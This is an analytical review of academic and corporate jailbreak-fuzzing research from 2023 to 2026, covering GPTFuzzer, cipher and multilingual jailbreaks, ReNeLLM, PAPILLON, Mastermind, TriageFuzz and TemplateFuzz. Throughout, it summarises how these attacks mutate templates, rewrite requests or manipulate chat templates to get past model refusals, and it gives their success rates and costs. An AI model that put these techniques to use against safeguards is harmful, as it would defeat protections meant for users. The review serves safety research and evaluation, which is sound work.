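The team also could not buy access to every model. In *GPTFUZZER*, it says it had no developer access to Anthropic's Claude 2 or Google's PaLM 2 and Bard, so it attacked them through their websites. This was practical for testing a few finished templates but would have been slow for a search of tens of thousands of queries, so the team ran the search on models that anyone could download or that OpenAI sold to developers.

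An attacker with a working fuzzer needed only a few cents and a few hundred queries to find a way past a refusal, and did not need to know much about writing jailbreaks. The team publicly released its code and the judge, which was the hardest part to reproduce.

### From the preprint to the conference paper

The team renamed GPTFuzzer and changed much else about the project, so readers who know it only by the old name may have an outdated idea of its results.

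The preprint's best-known claim is a success rate of over 90% on ChatGPT and Llama 2, even with poor starting templates. For Llama 2, at least, that figure relies on the best five templates together, and the best single template reached around 50% on unseen questions. On ChatGPT, the team started the fuzzer from the only three templates that had never worked, and it found a template that succeeded on every question. The conference paper's abstract has no success rate, and its introduction no longer includes the preprint's claim to be "the most effective and universal black-box approach" against several commercial models. Yu and colleagues instead call the work "a pioneering effort".

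Llama-2-7B-Chat was a target in both papers, but its results aren't directly comparable because the papers used different sets of questions. In the preprint, the fuzzer was tested on the 46 questions for which all 77 templates had failed on that model. It succeeded on 43 of them, with an average of 178 queries. In the conference paper, it succeeded on 90 out of 100 questions, with an average of 345 queries. The weaker result may be due to harder questions, since these 100 were ones for which every template had failed on two models.

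The preprint also includes a test missing from the conference paper, in which the team gave the fuzzer only the five seeds that had worked best on Llama 2. The fuzzer then got the model to answer all 46 questions, with an average of 22 queries for each. Choosing good seeds thus cut the number of queries to about an eighth. A few of the Nanyang group's 77 prompts were far more useful than the rest, which made the collection more valuable than its size suggests. The number of queries an attack needed therefore depended heavily on what the attacker already knew.

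The commercial targets changed as companies released new models. The team replaced Bard with Google's Gemini 1.0 in the transfer test, and added an older version of Claude and two of Google's open-weight Gemma models. The team did not fully update the project's website. The abstract on the *GPTFUZZER* project page gives ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Claude 2 as examples of the models tested, while the preprint's abstract lists Vicuna instead of Claude 2.

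Several of the other changes make the conference paper more careful. The team repeated its experiments and reported how much the results varied, added a comparison with MasterKey, and included a paragraph on limitations. Yu and colleagues thank the conference's anonymous reviewers for their suggestions, and some of these additions look like typical reviewers' requests. However, the search for widely effective templates no longer uses separate test questions, which makes that part of the paper less careful.

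### How much the judge's mistakes matter

Yu and colleagues acknowledge one limitation, which is that the judge makes mistakes that "could misguide the fuzzing process". They suggest that later researchers combine several models to reduce these mistakes, but they do not work out how the mistakes affect their own results. The effect is very different in the two experiments.

The judge's errors have only a small effect on the scores for the best single template. If the judge made errors at the same rates as in its test, the measured 89.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo would correspond to a true rate of about 95%, and the 57.8% on Llama 2 to about 60%. The published scores would be slightly too low because the judge would have produced more false negatives than false positives.

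The single-question experiment is much more sensitive to the judge's false positives, because the fuzzer stopped as soon as the judge accepted any response. One false positive was enough to count a question as unlocked. At a false-positive rate of 2.71%, a fuzzer that never succeeded would get one after an average of 37 queries, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 500 queries without one. It would therefore score 100 out of 100 on both models.

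The fuzzer needed an average of 225 queries on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 345 on Llama 2. The judge therefore accepted only about 0.4% and 0.3% of their responses, respectively, so its false-positive rate in this experiment must have been far below 2.71%. Perhaps most of the responses were flat refusals, which are easy to recognise.

But with so few accepted responses, even a very small error rate matters. If the judge wrongly accepted one in a thousand failed responses across the experiment, about 23 of the 97 successes on GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 35 of the 90 on Llama 2 would be false. Yu and colleagues do not report checking the accepted responses by hand, which would have taken a few hours at the speed of their original labelling.

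In the other experiment, the judge accepted one template on 89 of the same 100 questions. Occasional random errors can't explain that score, so GPT-3.5 Turbo could probably be made to answer most of the questions. The query counts are less certain. If false alarms ended some searches early, the fuzzer would have needed more queries per question to find a real success.

Systematic errors by the judge would be more serious than random ones. A template might regularly lead a model to answer in a cooperative tone while withholding the requested content, and the judge might misclassify these answers as compliance. The fuzzer would then score the template highly and produce more like it, and both experiments would overstate the results. The judge's training data included partial refusals, which should have made this less likely, but those refusals were all responses to the 77 human-written templates.

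## Tencent, Alibaba and other company labs, 2023 to 2026

Like Ant Group, Tencent, Alibaba, Meituan and Baidu were involved in jailbreak research. Between August 2023 and November 2024, their staff co-wrote at least six papers with university researchers on automated jailbreaks or automated safety testing. None of the six teams described its method as fuzzing, although Meituan's came close to doing so.

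The six papers come from checks of the title pages of known collaborations, so they show what forms the collaborations took but not how common they were. The checks did not cover RealAI, Huawei, ByteDance or 360, or Ant's later work. Any of these companies may have published relevant papers, especially in 2025 and 2026.

### Interns at Tencent, a doctoral student at Alibaba

The earliest of the six came from Tencent AI Lab, a research unit of the company behind the messaging app WeChat. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in ordinary language also refuse them in cipher. Three of the seven authors did the work as interns at the lab. One, Youliang Yuan, came from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, in mainland China, and the other two from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The corresponding author,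 Pinjia He, from the same university as Yuan, was the only one with no Tencent affiliation.

The team took 199 questions in each of 11 areas from a Chinese safety benchmark, translated them into English, and gave both versions to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged the answers. Human reviewers found its judgments on questions about crime 96.3% accurate on average.

With the most effective English cipher, an average of 72.1% of GPT-4's responses were unsafe, compared with 23.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4's greater ability, since a model has to understand a cipher before it can answer in it. Their figures for crime support this. The unsafe rates for crime were 68.3% for GPT-4 and 37.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but in a sample of 50 responses from each model, all of GPT-4's made sense and only 48% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. If the unsafe responses all made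 sense, about 78% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's intelligible responses were unsafe. A sample of 50 allows only a rough estimate, but garbled answers could account for all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's apparent safety advantage.

In another of the team's tests, which imitated the cipher set-up in ordinary language, 70.9% of GPT-4's responses were unsafe, compared with 38.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Nonsensical responses can't account for this gap, because nearly all the responses from both models made sense. GPT-4 probably did worse because it followed the unusual instructions more closely.

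Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, ran a joint PhD programme with Nanyang Technological University. Yue Deng, a student in the programme, was first author on a paper about jailbreaks in different languages. A joint doctorate normally lasts for years, so it is a much closer tie than an internship of a few months. Her co-authors were two DAMO researchers and Sinno Jialin Pan, who listed both Nanyang and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. None of the four had worked on MasterKey, so this was a separate group at the same university. The paper gives DAMO's location as Singapore, so a Chinese company's name on a title page doesn't necessarily mean the work was done in China.

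In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Yue Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether safety training done mostly in English also protects people who use other languages. They took 300 harmful questions from an Anthropic dataset and 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and had native speakers translate them into nine languages. Without any jailbreak, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to two of the 315 questions in English. In the other languages, its unsafe rate averaged 10.2%, and in Bengali it was 28.3%. GPT-4's unsafe rate averaged 6.0% in those languages and was 12.7% in Bengali.

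ChatGPT's rate rises to 44.8% if a question counts as unsafe when the model answers it unsafely in any of the languages tried. This fairly measures what a persistent attacker could do, but not the risk to an ordinary Bengali speaker, who would ask in one language.

The team then added a popular English template from Jailbreak Chat, the site that had supplied the Nanyang prompt study. The template raised ChatGPT's unsafe rate in English from 0.6% to 72.1%, and switching to other languages raised it only to 80.9%.

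Deng and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning ChatGPT on multilingual safety examples it had generated. They report that unsafe answers fell by 6.24% without the template and 20.92% with it. These figures appear to be percentage points, in which case about 60% of answers to prompts with the template were still unsafe. The researchers also found a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

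### Meituan and Nanjing University

Four employees of Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, worked with three researchers at Nanjing University on ReNeLLM, which uses language models to rewrite a harmful request so that the target is less likely to refuse it. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, which mentions no internship. They thank China's National Science Foundation and a research foundation in Liaoning province for funding. They do not list Meituan as a funder, though it presumably paid its employees for their work.

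The team tested ReNeLLM with 520 harmful requests on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. A single generated prompt succeeded 58.9% of the time on GPT-4 and 51.2% on Llama 2 7B. When the team allowed six prompts per request and counted the request as a success if any of them worked, the rates rose to 96.0% and 95.8%. Repetition alone could explain the increase on Llama 2, because six independent attempts at 51.2% would succeed at least once 98.6% of the time.

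The method took an average of 132 seconds per successful jailbreak on Llama 2, compared with 565 and 956 seconds for two earlier automated methods.

Ding and colleagues devoted much of their paper to defences. OpenAI's moderation tool failed to flag any of 368 prompts that had worked on every model. GPT-4, used as a classifier, detected harm much better and cut the success rate of ReNeLLM's prompts by 89.4 points. Yet it had answered most of the prompts when it was the target, so being able to detect a harmful request evidently didn't ensure that it would refuse.

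A simple instruction to put safety first reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4 from 74.7% to 4.9%. On GPT-3.5 the same instruction reduced it only from 95.9% to 82.1%, but adding a reminder to scrutinise the request brought it down to 3.3%. Fine-tuning was less reliable. After the team fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on examples of one form of the attack, a closely related form stopped working, but another still succeeded 88.1% of the time.

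### Testing at scale at Alibaba and Baidu

In 2024, Alibaba and Baidu staff helped build much larger tests. *S-Eval* (Xiaohan Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which one language model writes test questions and another judges the answers. Seven of the paper's authors were at Zhejiang University and five at Alibaba. The title page doesn't name an Alibaba unit or indicate an internship, so the documented tie is co-authorship by company staff. Yuan and colleagues write that their unnamed "industrial partner" already used the system.

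S-Eval has 20,000 basic questions, half in Chinese and half in English, covering 102 kinds of risk. The team applied ten known attacks to each question to produce another 200,000 test cases. Commercial models are poorly suited to writing such questions because they have learned to refuse harmful requests, so the team trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-14B-Chat to write them. People with years of content review experience wrote or rewrote some of the training examples. Yuan and colleagues don't say where these reviewers worked, but a large internet company employs many such people.

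The researchers asked 21 models a sample of the questions. Averaged across the models tested in Chinese, plain questions led to harmful responses 40.0% of the time, and questions with an attack 48.5%. But for 98.6% of questions, at least one of the ten attacks succeeded.

In Chinese, GPT-4 Turbo gave harmful responses to 42.3% of plain questions but only 34.0% of questions with an attack. Attacks therefore lowered the rate on average, possibly because some were easier to recognise than the plain question. Even so, for 95.1% of questions, at least one attack worked. The high rate for plain questions probably reflects S-Eval's broad definition of harm, which includes poor advice as well as help with crime.

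Alibaba had a commercial interest in the results because three of its Qwen models were tested. The results show no obvious sign of favouritism. Baidu's Ernie Bot 4.0 had the highest safety score on plain questions in both languages, and Qwen-72B-Chat led only among the open-weight models tested in Chinese. However, the team used a Qwen model to write the questions, which could have affected the comparison in ways that can't be seen in the scores.

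Two of S-Eval's Alibaba authors, Yuefeng Chen and Hui Xue, also appear on *MRJ-Agent* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, November 2024), which presents an automated attack agent that pursues a forbidden request over several turns of conversation. The first author, Fengxiang Wang of Beijing Institute of Technology, did the work during an internship at Alibaba. Other authors came from Tsinghua University and from Nanyang, where at least three sets of researchers had by then written papers on jailbreaks. The overlap in authors suggests that Alibaba built attacks and evaluations as part of the same programme.

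Three Baidu researchers co-wrote *JAILJUDGE* (Fan Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a study of judges, which decide whether a jailbreak has succeeded. The paper provides more than 35,000 training examples and over 10,000 human-labelled test examples, in ten languages. The other four authors were at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, mostly on its Guangzhou campus in mainland China, and at the University of Birmingham in the UK.

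GPT-4 achieved an F1 score of only 55% as a judge on the harder examples. (F1 combines the share of real successes that a judge finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right.) The Tencent, DAMO and Meituan teams had all relied on GPT-4 to judge responses in their earlier papers, but the low score doesn't necessarily invalidate their results. Liu and colleagues had deliberately collected difficult cases, the Tencent team's human check found few errors, and the DAMO team reported close agreement between GPT-4 and human reviewers, with a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the Tencent and DAMO checks each covered only a small part of the data, and neither involved the disguised requests in the Meituan study.

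Liu and colleagues trained their own judge, which scores each response from 1 to 10 and explains the score. They used these scores to make existing attacks about 29% more effective on average. They then used the same judge as a filter, which reduced the average attack success rate from 40.46% to 0.15%. The second figure means little without the number of harmless requests the filter would also block, because a filter that blocked everything would reduce the rate to zero.

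The project cost more than $100,000, about 250 times what the Nanyang group spent on queries for its 2023 prompt study. The sums aren't directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues' figure covers the whole benchmark, but the difference suggests that company resources mattered more for building large labelled datasets than for finding jailbreaks.

### How much of this was fuzzing

Two searches of a preprint archive for work on jailbreak fuzzing found six papers that use the term for their own method. *GPTFUZZER*, which has an author from Ant Group, is the earliest. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) keeps *GPTFUZZER*'s overall workflow. It adds a new template to the pool only if the template works on at least one question.

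The other four depart further from the original. *PAPILLON* (2024) begins with an empty seed pool and fills it automatically, so it doesn't need prompts collected from users. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) extends the approach to models that generate images. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) uses chat templates as seeds. These are the standard formatting that separates the parts of a conversation, not jailbreak templates.

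*Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search through combinations of stored strategies. Each strategy can be on or off, so N strategies give 2^N combinations, and 20 strategies give more than a million. The program therefore concentrates on combinations similar to those that have scored well. This is still fuzzing, although the program varies a list of strategies rather than the text itself.

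By comparison, most of the company papers lack the feedback central to a fuzzer, where the results of one round influence the next. The Tencent and DAMO teams each applied a fixed set of ciphers or translations to a fixed set of questions. Alibaba and Zhejiang University wrote their test questions first and then put them to each model. The judge that Baidu staff helped build could be part of a fuzzer, but it doesn't search for jailbreaks by itself. The agent in MRJ-Agent searches in a different way, by carrying on a conversation with the target.

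Whether ReNeLLM counts as a fuzzer depends on the definition. It varies a request at random, tries the result on the target, uses a judge to evaluate the response and repeats until an attempt succeeds. But after a failure it returns to the original request, and it keeps no pool of successful variants for later rounds. It could qualify under a broad definition, such as the one in Manès and colleagues' 2018 survey, but not under one that requires a fuzzer to keep and reuse what has worked. Ding and colleagues themselves describe it as automatic prompt generation.

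On the narrower definition, Ant Group is the only Chinese company with a confirmed part in jailbreak fuzzing. Including ReNeLLM would add Meituan.

### Security labs and AI labs

Company security labs and company AI labs may study jailbreaks differently. A security researcher typically wants to know what an attacker with limited access could achieve and what resources the attack would take, while an AI researcher is more likely to ask why a model's training failed and how to improve it. This difference is hard to test from the six title pages because they name only two company units, Tencent AI Lab and DAMO Academy, and both do AI research.

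| Paper | Company unit named | Authors listing the company | Recorded tie | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Youliang Yuan and colleagues | Tencent AI Lab | 6 of 7 | Three interns | Attack |
| Yue Deng and colleagues | DAMO Academy (Alibaba) | 3 of 4 | Joint PhD programme | Test set and defence |
| Ding and colleagues | None (Meituan) | 4 of 7 | Staff co-authors | Attack and defence |
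| Xiaohan Yuan and colleagues | None (Alibaba) | 5 of 12 | Staff co-authors | Evaluation |
| Fan Liu and colleagues | None (Baidu) | 3 of 7 | Staff co-authors | Judge and defence |
| Wang and colleagues | None (Alibaba) | 8 of 12 | One intern | Attack |

The Tencent and DAMO papers fit the expected pattern for AI labs. Both teams looked for kinds of input that developers had neglected in safety training, and both concluded that the training should be broader. Neither team treated the cost of an attack as a main result.

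The Ant and Northwestern paper is closer to what a security lab might produce. The team counted queries, estimated costs, informed the model providers and presented the work at a security conference. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, published their code and wrote for language-processing researchers, and their ethics statement doesn't mention contacting the providers first. But the Ant paper doesn't name a unit either, and its style may reflect Northwestern's researchers or the conference's expectations as much as anyone at Ant.

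AI labs also showed little sign of preferring attack to defence. Tencent's researchers concentrated on an attack, while researchers at DAMO built a test set and tried a remedy. At Alibaba, Chen and Xue worked on an evaluation system and an attack in the same year. A company has good reason to do both, because attacks supply test cases for evaluations, and evaluations show which attacks still work.

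### Did companies lead the research?

Companies probably did not start this line of work. The Nanyang group published its prompt study in May 2023 and MasterKey in July, both without company authors. Tencent's paper followed in August, Ant's in September, DAMO's in October and Meituan's in November. Ant's fuzzer also started from the Nanyang prompts.

Four of those six papers from 2023 have a company author, but this doesn't show that companies dominated the field, because a search for company papers found most of the six. A fair count would start from every paper on the subject and then check who wrote it.

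The six fuzzing papers are a better starting point because the searches that found them did not select for company authors. Ant's role in one is clear, but the other five, including *TurboFuzzLLM*, can't be counted as purely academic without checking each author's employer, so the percentages of company and academic papers are not yet reliable.

Universities also seem to have had a large role in the company papers. All six have a first author with a university affiliation, including the Tencent and Alibaba interns and the DAMO doctoral student. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work. At least four of the six also have a corresponding author at a university. University researchers may have brought their own questions to the companies, but a company supervisor could equally have suggested the topic to a student.

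The best evidence for company influence on fuzzing is the later use of Ant and Northwestern's work. *TurboFuzzLLM* is largely an improved version of GPTFuzzer. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* argues that LLM-Fuzzer, the existing method, is unsuitable for image generators because it depends on ready-made jailbreak templates, which don't exist for them. Both papers start from a tool that a Chinese company helped to pay for, but that influence came through a single project with one company author.

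## University groups that took up fuzzing, 2023 to 2026

University groups without a company partner also took up fuzzing. A team from Wuhan University in mainland China and the University of California, Irvine, posted a jailbreak fuzzer on 11 September 2023, the same month as *GPTFUZZER*. Four more projects involving Chinese universities followed between September 2024 and April 2026. One of the four had company authors, and three had at least one author outside mainland China.

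### A summer project at Irvine

The September 2023 fuzzer, *FuzzLLM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), was largely a summer project. Its co-first author Dongyu Yao was an undergraduate at Wuhan. According to his CV (*CV Dongyu Yao*), he worked on it from June to September 2023 as a research assistant in a summer programme at Irvine under Professor Ian Harris. The cross-border arrangement ran in the opposite direction from the Ant project, in which a student at a US university worked for a Chinese company.

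The fourth author, Marcel Carlsson, came from the security industry. His speaker biography for BSidesLV, a security conference, describes him as an independent consultant. If he was still independent in 2023, the project probably had no company backing. The preprint names no funder. The team published the paper at ICASSP 2024, a signal-processing conference. In *About Me*, Yao also mentions an invitation to present it at ShmooCon, a hacker convention.

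The Irvine and Ant teams seem to have started using fuzzing independently. *FuzzLLM* does not cite *GPTFUZZER*, but both rely on the same Nanyang prompt study, from which *FuzzLLM* takes eight kinds of forbidden use. Its program produces thousands of prompts at once by filling gaps in a few general templates with different ingredients and questions.

FuzzLLM tries each prompt once and does not use the results to write better ones, so it is a fuzzer only in the broad sense, like Meituan's ReNeLLM.

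Yao and colleagues wanted to help developers find weaknesses before releasing a model. They had noticed that most prompts on Jailbreak Chat no longer worked on the July 2023 version of ChatGPT. Ant and Northwestern's results were much more alarming, but the two findings are compatible because an attacker needs only one template that works.

The team tested six open-weight models as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They divided the attacks into seven classes, drew 300 prompts from each class, and averaged the results over three random draws. That makes 12,600 queries to the two commercial models, which would have cost about $160 at the Nanyang study's average price per query. The team used the open-weight model Vicuna 13B as the judge to save money.

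FuzzLLM's prompts succeeded on average 75.3% of the time on Vicuna 13B, 23.6% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 13.5% on GPT-4. Success rates varied widely between classes of attack. On GPT-4, they ranged from 4.0% to 38.3%.

Yao and colleagues checked their judge by hand and found that it mislabelled 4.1% of responses. Two other open-weight models they considered mislabelled 11.6% and 14.4%. All the responses in this check came from Vicuna, so the judge's accuracy on other models is less certain. If it also mislabelled 4.1% of GPT-4's responses, the true success rate on GPT-4 could be between about 9% and 18%, depending on whether the errors were mostly false alarms or missed successes.

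The team also recreated the rewriting step from the Nanyang group's July 2023 preprint and tested it with their own questions. It scored 11.9% on GPT-4, 1.6 points behind FuzzLLM. That gap is smaller than the judge's error rate, although some errors would cancel out because the same judge scored both methods. FuzzLLM's combined attacks scored 19.6%, a more convincing lead.

### Wuhan, Zhejiang and Nanyang

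*PAPILLON* had eight authors, from Wuhan University, Zhejiang University and Nanyang Technological University, who presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in Seattle in 2025. None of them had worked on MasterKey, so the Nanyang authors were another separate group at that university.

The Wuhan researchers may have a personal connection with FuzzLLM. Yao lists a 2022 project at Wuhan under a professor called Qian Wang, and *PAPILLON* also has an author called Qian Wang. The 2022 project was about identifying people by how they walk, so it is poor evidence that either Yao or the Wuhan researchers learned about fuzzing from the other.

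*PAPILLON* takes its rule for choosing seeds and its settings for training a judge from *GPTFUZZER*. According to the *PAPILLON* software release, the team used the RoBERTa judge that the Ant and Northwestern team had made public. The university group could therefore skip the three days of labelling that had produced it.

PAPILLON differs from GPTFuzzer mainly in the source of its seeds. A language model writes a few new templates for each question, and those that work become seeds for the remaining questions. The team argues that attacks based on human-written templates depend heavily on the quality of those templates. The Ant and Northwestern team's test with its five best seeds supports this.

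Cost was another motive. The PAPILLON team kept its templates short because providers charge by length. In a small comparison on GPT-4, the team ran GPTFuzzer on ten questions and succeeded on three, using an average of 44.6 queries per question and spending about $22.55 in total, or $2.26 per question. In later tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Yu and colleagues reported a cost of under five cents per question, even though the fuzzer needed five times as many queries. The choice of target model could therefore affect a university's budget far more than the efficiency of the search.

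The team also added GPT-3.5 Turbo as a second judge. RoBERTa checks every response for harmful content, and GPT-3.5 Turbo then scores the flagged responses from 1 to 10, partly on whether they answer the question. This makes the search less likely to stop at a false alarm. If the second judge let through one in ten of RoBERTa's false alarms, a fuzzer that never succeeded would stop at a false alarm after about 370 queries on average, instead of 37. But the second judge can't recover a real success that RoBERTa has rejected.

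The reported success rates are over 90% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 80% on GPT-4 and 74% on Gemini Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### A phone maker joins in

In January 2026, *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* presented Mastermind, the program that searches through combinations of strategies. Two of the paper's five authors were at Southeast University in mainland China, one was at Nanyang, and two were at the research institute of OPPO, a Chinese phone maker. At least two Chinese companies, Ant Group and OPPO, therefore have a confirmed part in jailbreak fuzzing.

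Mastermind keeps little of GPTFuzzer beyond the basic cycle of varying, testing and reusing attacks. A program extracts its strategies from successful conversations with a practice model. The team then tested it on models including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and reports substantially higher success rates than earlier methods.

Mastermind attacks a model through conversation, and an attack succeeds if any reply within the permitted number of turns scores above a threshold. The program can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. This is a realistic picture of a determined attacker, but it gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, so a small error rate per reply can become a large one per conversation. With the 2.71% false-positive rate that RoBERTa had in its original test, a ten-turn conversation in which the model never complied would have a 24%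 chance of counting as a success, assuming independent errors. Mastermind's judge may be more accurate.

### Fewer queries at Shandong

TriageFuzz is the only one of the five projects from a single university. Chen, Meng and colleagues posted its paper, *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, in March 2026. All nine authors are at Shandong University in mainland China.

The team treats jailbreaking as fuzz testing, as *GPTFUZZER* does, but criticises *GPTFUZZER* for changing prompts blindly. TriageFuzz uses an open-weight model to estimate which parts of a prompt are worth changing, so that it sends fewer unsuccessful variants to the target. The researchers tested it on six open-weight and three commercial models. They report that it reached a 90% success rate with over 70% fewer queries than rival methods. With 25 queries, it succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-4o and 94% on GPT-3.5.

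The query count excludes work on the open-weight model. That work takes computing time, but the commercial provider neither charges for it nor sees it. This could suit a university that has its own hardware.

TriageFuzz can work only if different models tend to refuse the same prompts. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal states to estimate how likely the model was to refuse each prompt. Different models' rankings of the same prompts often had a rank correlation close to 0.90, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

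This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones. If half the prompts were harmful and every model ranked all of those above the harmless half, the correlation would be 0.75 even if the models' rankings within each half were unrelated. A correlation of 0.90 would then imply one of about 0.6 within the halves. The models would still agree to a useful extent about which harmful requests are worst, but much less than they agree across the whole set. The team's finding that the choice of open-weight model changed success rates by no more than 3% is more direct evidence that the method works.

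### Software testers at Tianjin

*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (April 2026) has six authors. Five worked at Tianjin University, most of them listing its School of Computer Software, and the sixth, Yongqiang Tian, was at Monash University in Australia. They classify the work as software security engineering, and it resembles conventional software testing more than the other papers do. The program varies one structural element of a chat template at a time, so that a tester can see which element is vulnerable.

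TemplateFuzz adapts GPTFuzzer's rule for choosing seeds, but the team built its own judge, a set of simple rules learned from labelled responses that runs faster than a language model. The team also measured how much an attack damages the model's ordinary performance, which the Ant and Northwestern papers had not done. This matters because a model that produces nonsense is of little use to an attacker. TemplateFuzz reduced accuracy by an average of 1.1%, compared with over 9.5% for an earlier attack on chat templates.

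The average success rate on twelve open-weight models was 98.2%, which is 9.1% to 47.9% higher than the rates of rival methods. If those differences are in percentage points, the best rival averaged 89.1%, so these models were already easy to jailbreak.

The 98.2% success rate also applies to an attacker who runs a copy of the model and controls its formatting. That attacker could retrain the model until it stopped refusing. Customers of a commercial service usually can't change the chat template, so the team had to imitate one inside an ordinary prompt when testing five commercial models. The success rate on those models averaged 90%, which is the more relevant figure for public chatbots.

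### Why the success rates can't be ranked

FuzzLLM, PAPILLON and TemplateFuzz counted different things, so the rise in their scores is not a reliable measure of progress. FuzzLLM scored 13.5% on GPT-4 in 2023, PAPILLON scored over 80% in 2024, and TemplateFuzz scored 98.2% on open-weight models in 2026.

FuzzLLM's figure is the share of single prompts that succeeded, while PAPILLON could try many prompts on each question and stop when one worked. If every FuzzLLM prompt had an independent 13.5% chance of success, 12 prompts per question would succeed on 82% of questions. Some questions are harder than others, so the same number of tries would probably succeed on fewer of them. Even so, a large part of the gap between the two methods could come from the number of attempts.

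The questions differ too. FuzzLLM's eight forbidden uses included the two that GPT-4 had answered without any jailbreak in the Nanyang study. If GPT-4 had still answered those questions every time, and the judge had counted the answers as violations, FuzzLLM would have scored at least 25%, assuming its prompts covered the eight uses equally. It scored about half that, so some questions that succeeded easily in the Nanyang study may have failed in FuzzLLM. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4, the jailbreak wording may have provoked refusals, or the judge may have considered the answers harmless.

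PAPILLON's score on one question can depend on the other questions in the set. The program reuses templates that worked on easy questions when it tries harder ones, so adding a few easy questions could improve its results on the rest.

Judges also make results differ, partly because each team has to choose which scores count as a success. PAPILLON's team used a ten-point scale and found harmful content in responses that scored 4 or more. But some responses below 7 had little to do with the question, and most were clear successes only from 8 upwards. Setting the threshold at 4 instead of 8 would produce a higher success rate from the same responses.

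When Yao and colleagues cut Vicuna's responses off after 64 tokens, FuzzLLM's success rate rose from about 75% to 82%, even though the shorter responses contained less harmful material. Vicuna often repeated the forbidden question before answering it, and the judge counted the repeated question as a violation.

Yao and colleagues considered it unfair to compare their results directly with earlier ones, because the models had changed and, they said, the Nanyang group had not released its test data. The complaint about data is odd, since the group had published its 78 prompts, though Yao and colleagues may have meant the complete tests. They instead reran a version of the older method themselves. Comparisons within one paper are much more informative than comparisons between headline rates, but they can still favour the new method, because its inventors know best how to tune it and also choose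 the test conditions.

### Whether teams became more domestic

A 2026 paper with only Shandong authors might suggest that Chinese researchers were relying less on foreign partners. The table covers the five projects above and the Ant and Northwestern project, whose two papers count as one. All six projects have at least one author at a mainland Chinese university or a company headquartered in China.

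| Project | First posted | Institutions in mainland China | Institutions elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FuzzLLM | 2023 | Wuhan | UC Irvine (US) |
| GPTFuzzer, later LLM-Fuzzer | 2023 | Ant Group (the preprint also lists Zhejiang) | Northwestern (US) |
| PAPILLON | 2024 | Wuhan, Zhejiang | Nanyang (Singapore) |
| Mastermind | 2026 | Southeast, OPPO | Nanyang (Singapore) |
| TriageFuzz | 2026 | Shandong | None |
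| TemplateFuzz | 2026 | Tianjin | Monash (Australia) |

All three projects from 2023 and 2024 were cross-border, as were two of the three from 2026. This difference is no evidence of a trend, because the one domestic project would have a one-in-two chance of falling in 2026 if the dates were assigned at random.

The sample also omits *TurboFuzzLLM*, *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* and *Red Teaming LLMs via Linguistic-Aware Fuzzing* because it has not been established where their authors worked. The last paper, by Yuan, Luo and colleagues, describes Lingfuzz, a program that varies the language of harmful instructions. If all three turned out to be domestic Chinese projects, the results would change considerably.

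Counting projects also gives equal weight to very different ties. Mastermind and TemplateFuzz each had only one author outside mainland China and would count as domestic without that person. A single foreign affiliation may mean a close partnership, or just a former colleague who has changed jobs, as seems to have happened with the Nanyang group's Australian author.

Both projects from 2023 in the sample had a US university, while the later cross-border projects had partners in Singapore or Australia. Four later projects are too few to show that collaboration with US universities declined, and none of the papers explains its choice of partners. Testing for a decline would require a list of all jailbreak-fuzzing papers from each year, with every author's institution, and a comparison with AI security research in general to see whether any change was specific to fuzzing.

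## Which models were attacked, and why

In 2023, the Nanyang group attacked American chatbots almost exclusively. By 2026, teams with Chinese members routinely attacked Chinese models too, though mostly open-weight ones. The table lists the targets of the two Nanyang studies and four fuzzing projects. FuzzLLM and PAPILLON both attacked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the table omits them because their full target lists still need checking.

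| Date of version | Project | Team | Commercial targets | Open-weight targets | Chinese models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Nanyang prompt study | Nanyang, New South Wales, Virginia Tech | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | None | 0 of 2 |
| February 2024 (preprint July 2023) | MasterKey, by Deng and colleagues | Nanyang, New South Wales, Huazhong, Virginia Tech | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, Bing Chat, Ernie (small trial) | None | 1 of 5 |
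| August 2024 (preprint September 2023) | LLM-Fuzzer, by Yu and colleagues | Northwestern, Ant Group | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0, Claude 1.2, Claude 2.0, PaLM 2 | Llama 2 (three sizes), Vicuna (two), Gemma (two), Baichuan-13B, ChatGLM2-6B | 2 of 15 |
| January 2026 | Mastermind, in *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* | Southeast, Nanyang, OPPO | GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 (Pro and Flash) | Llama 3 (two versions), Qwen2.5 (three sizes), DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 | 5 of 15 |
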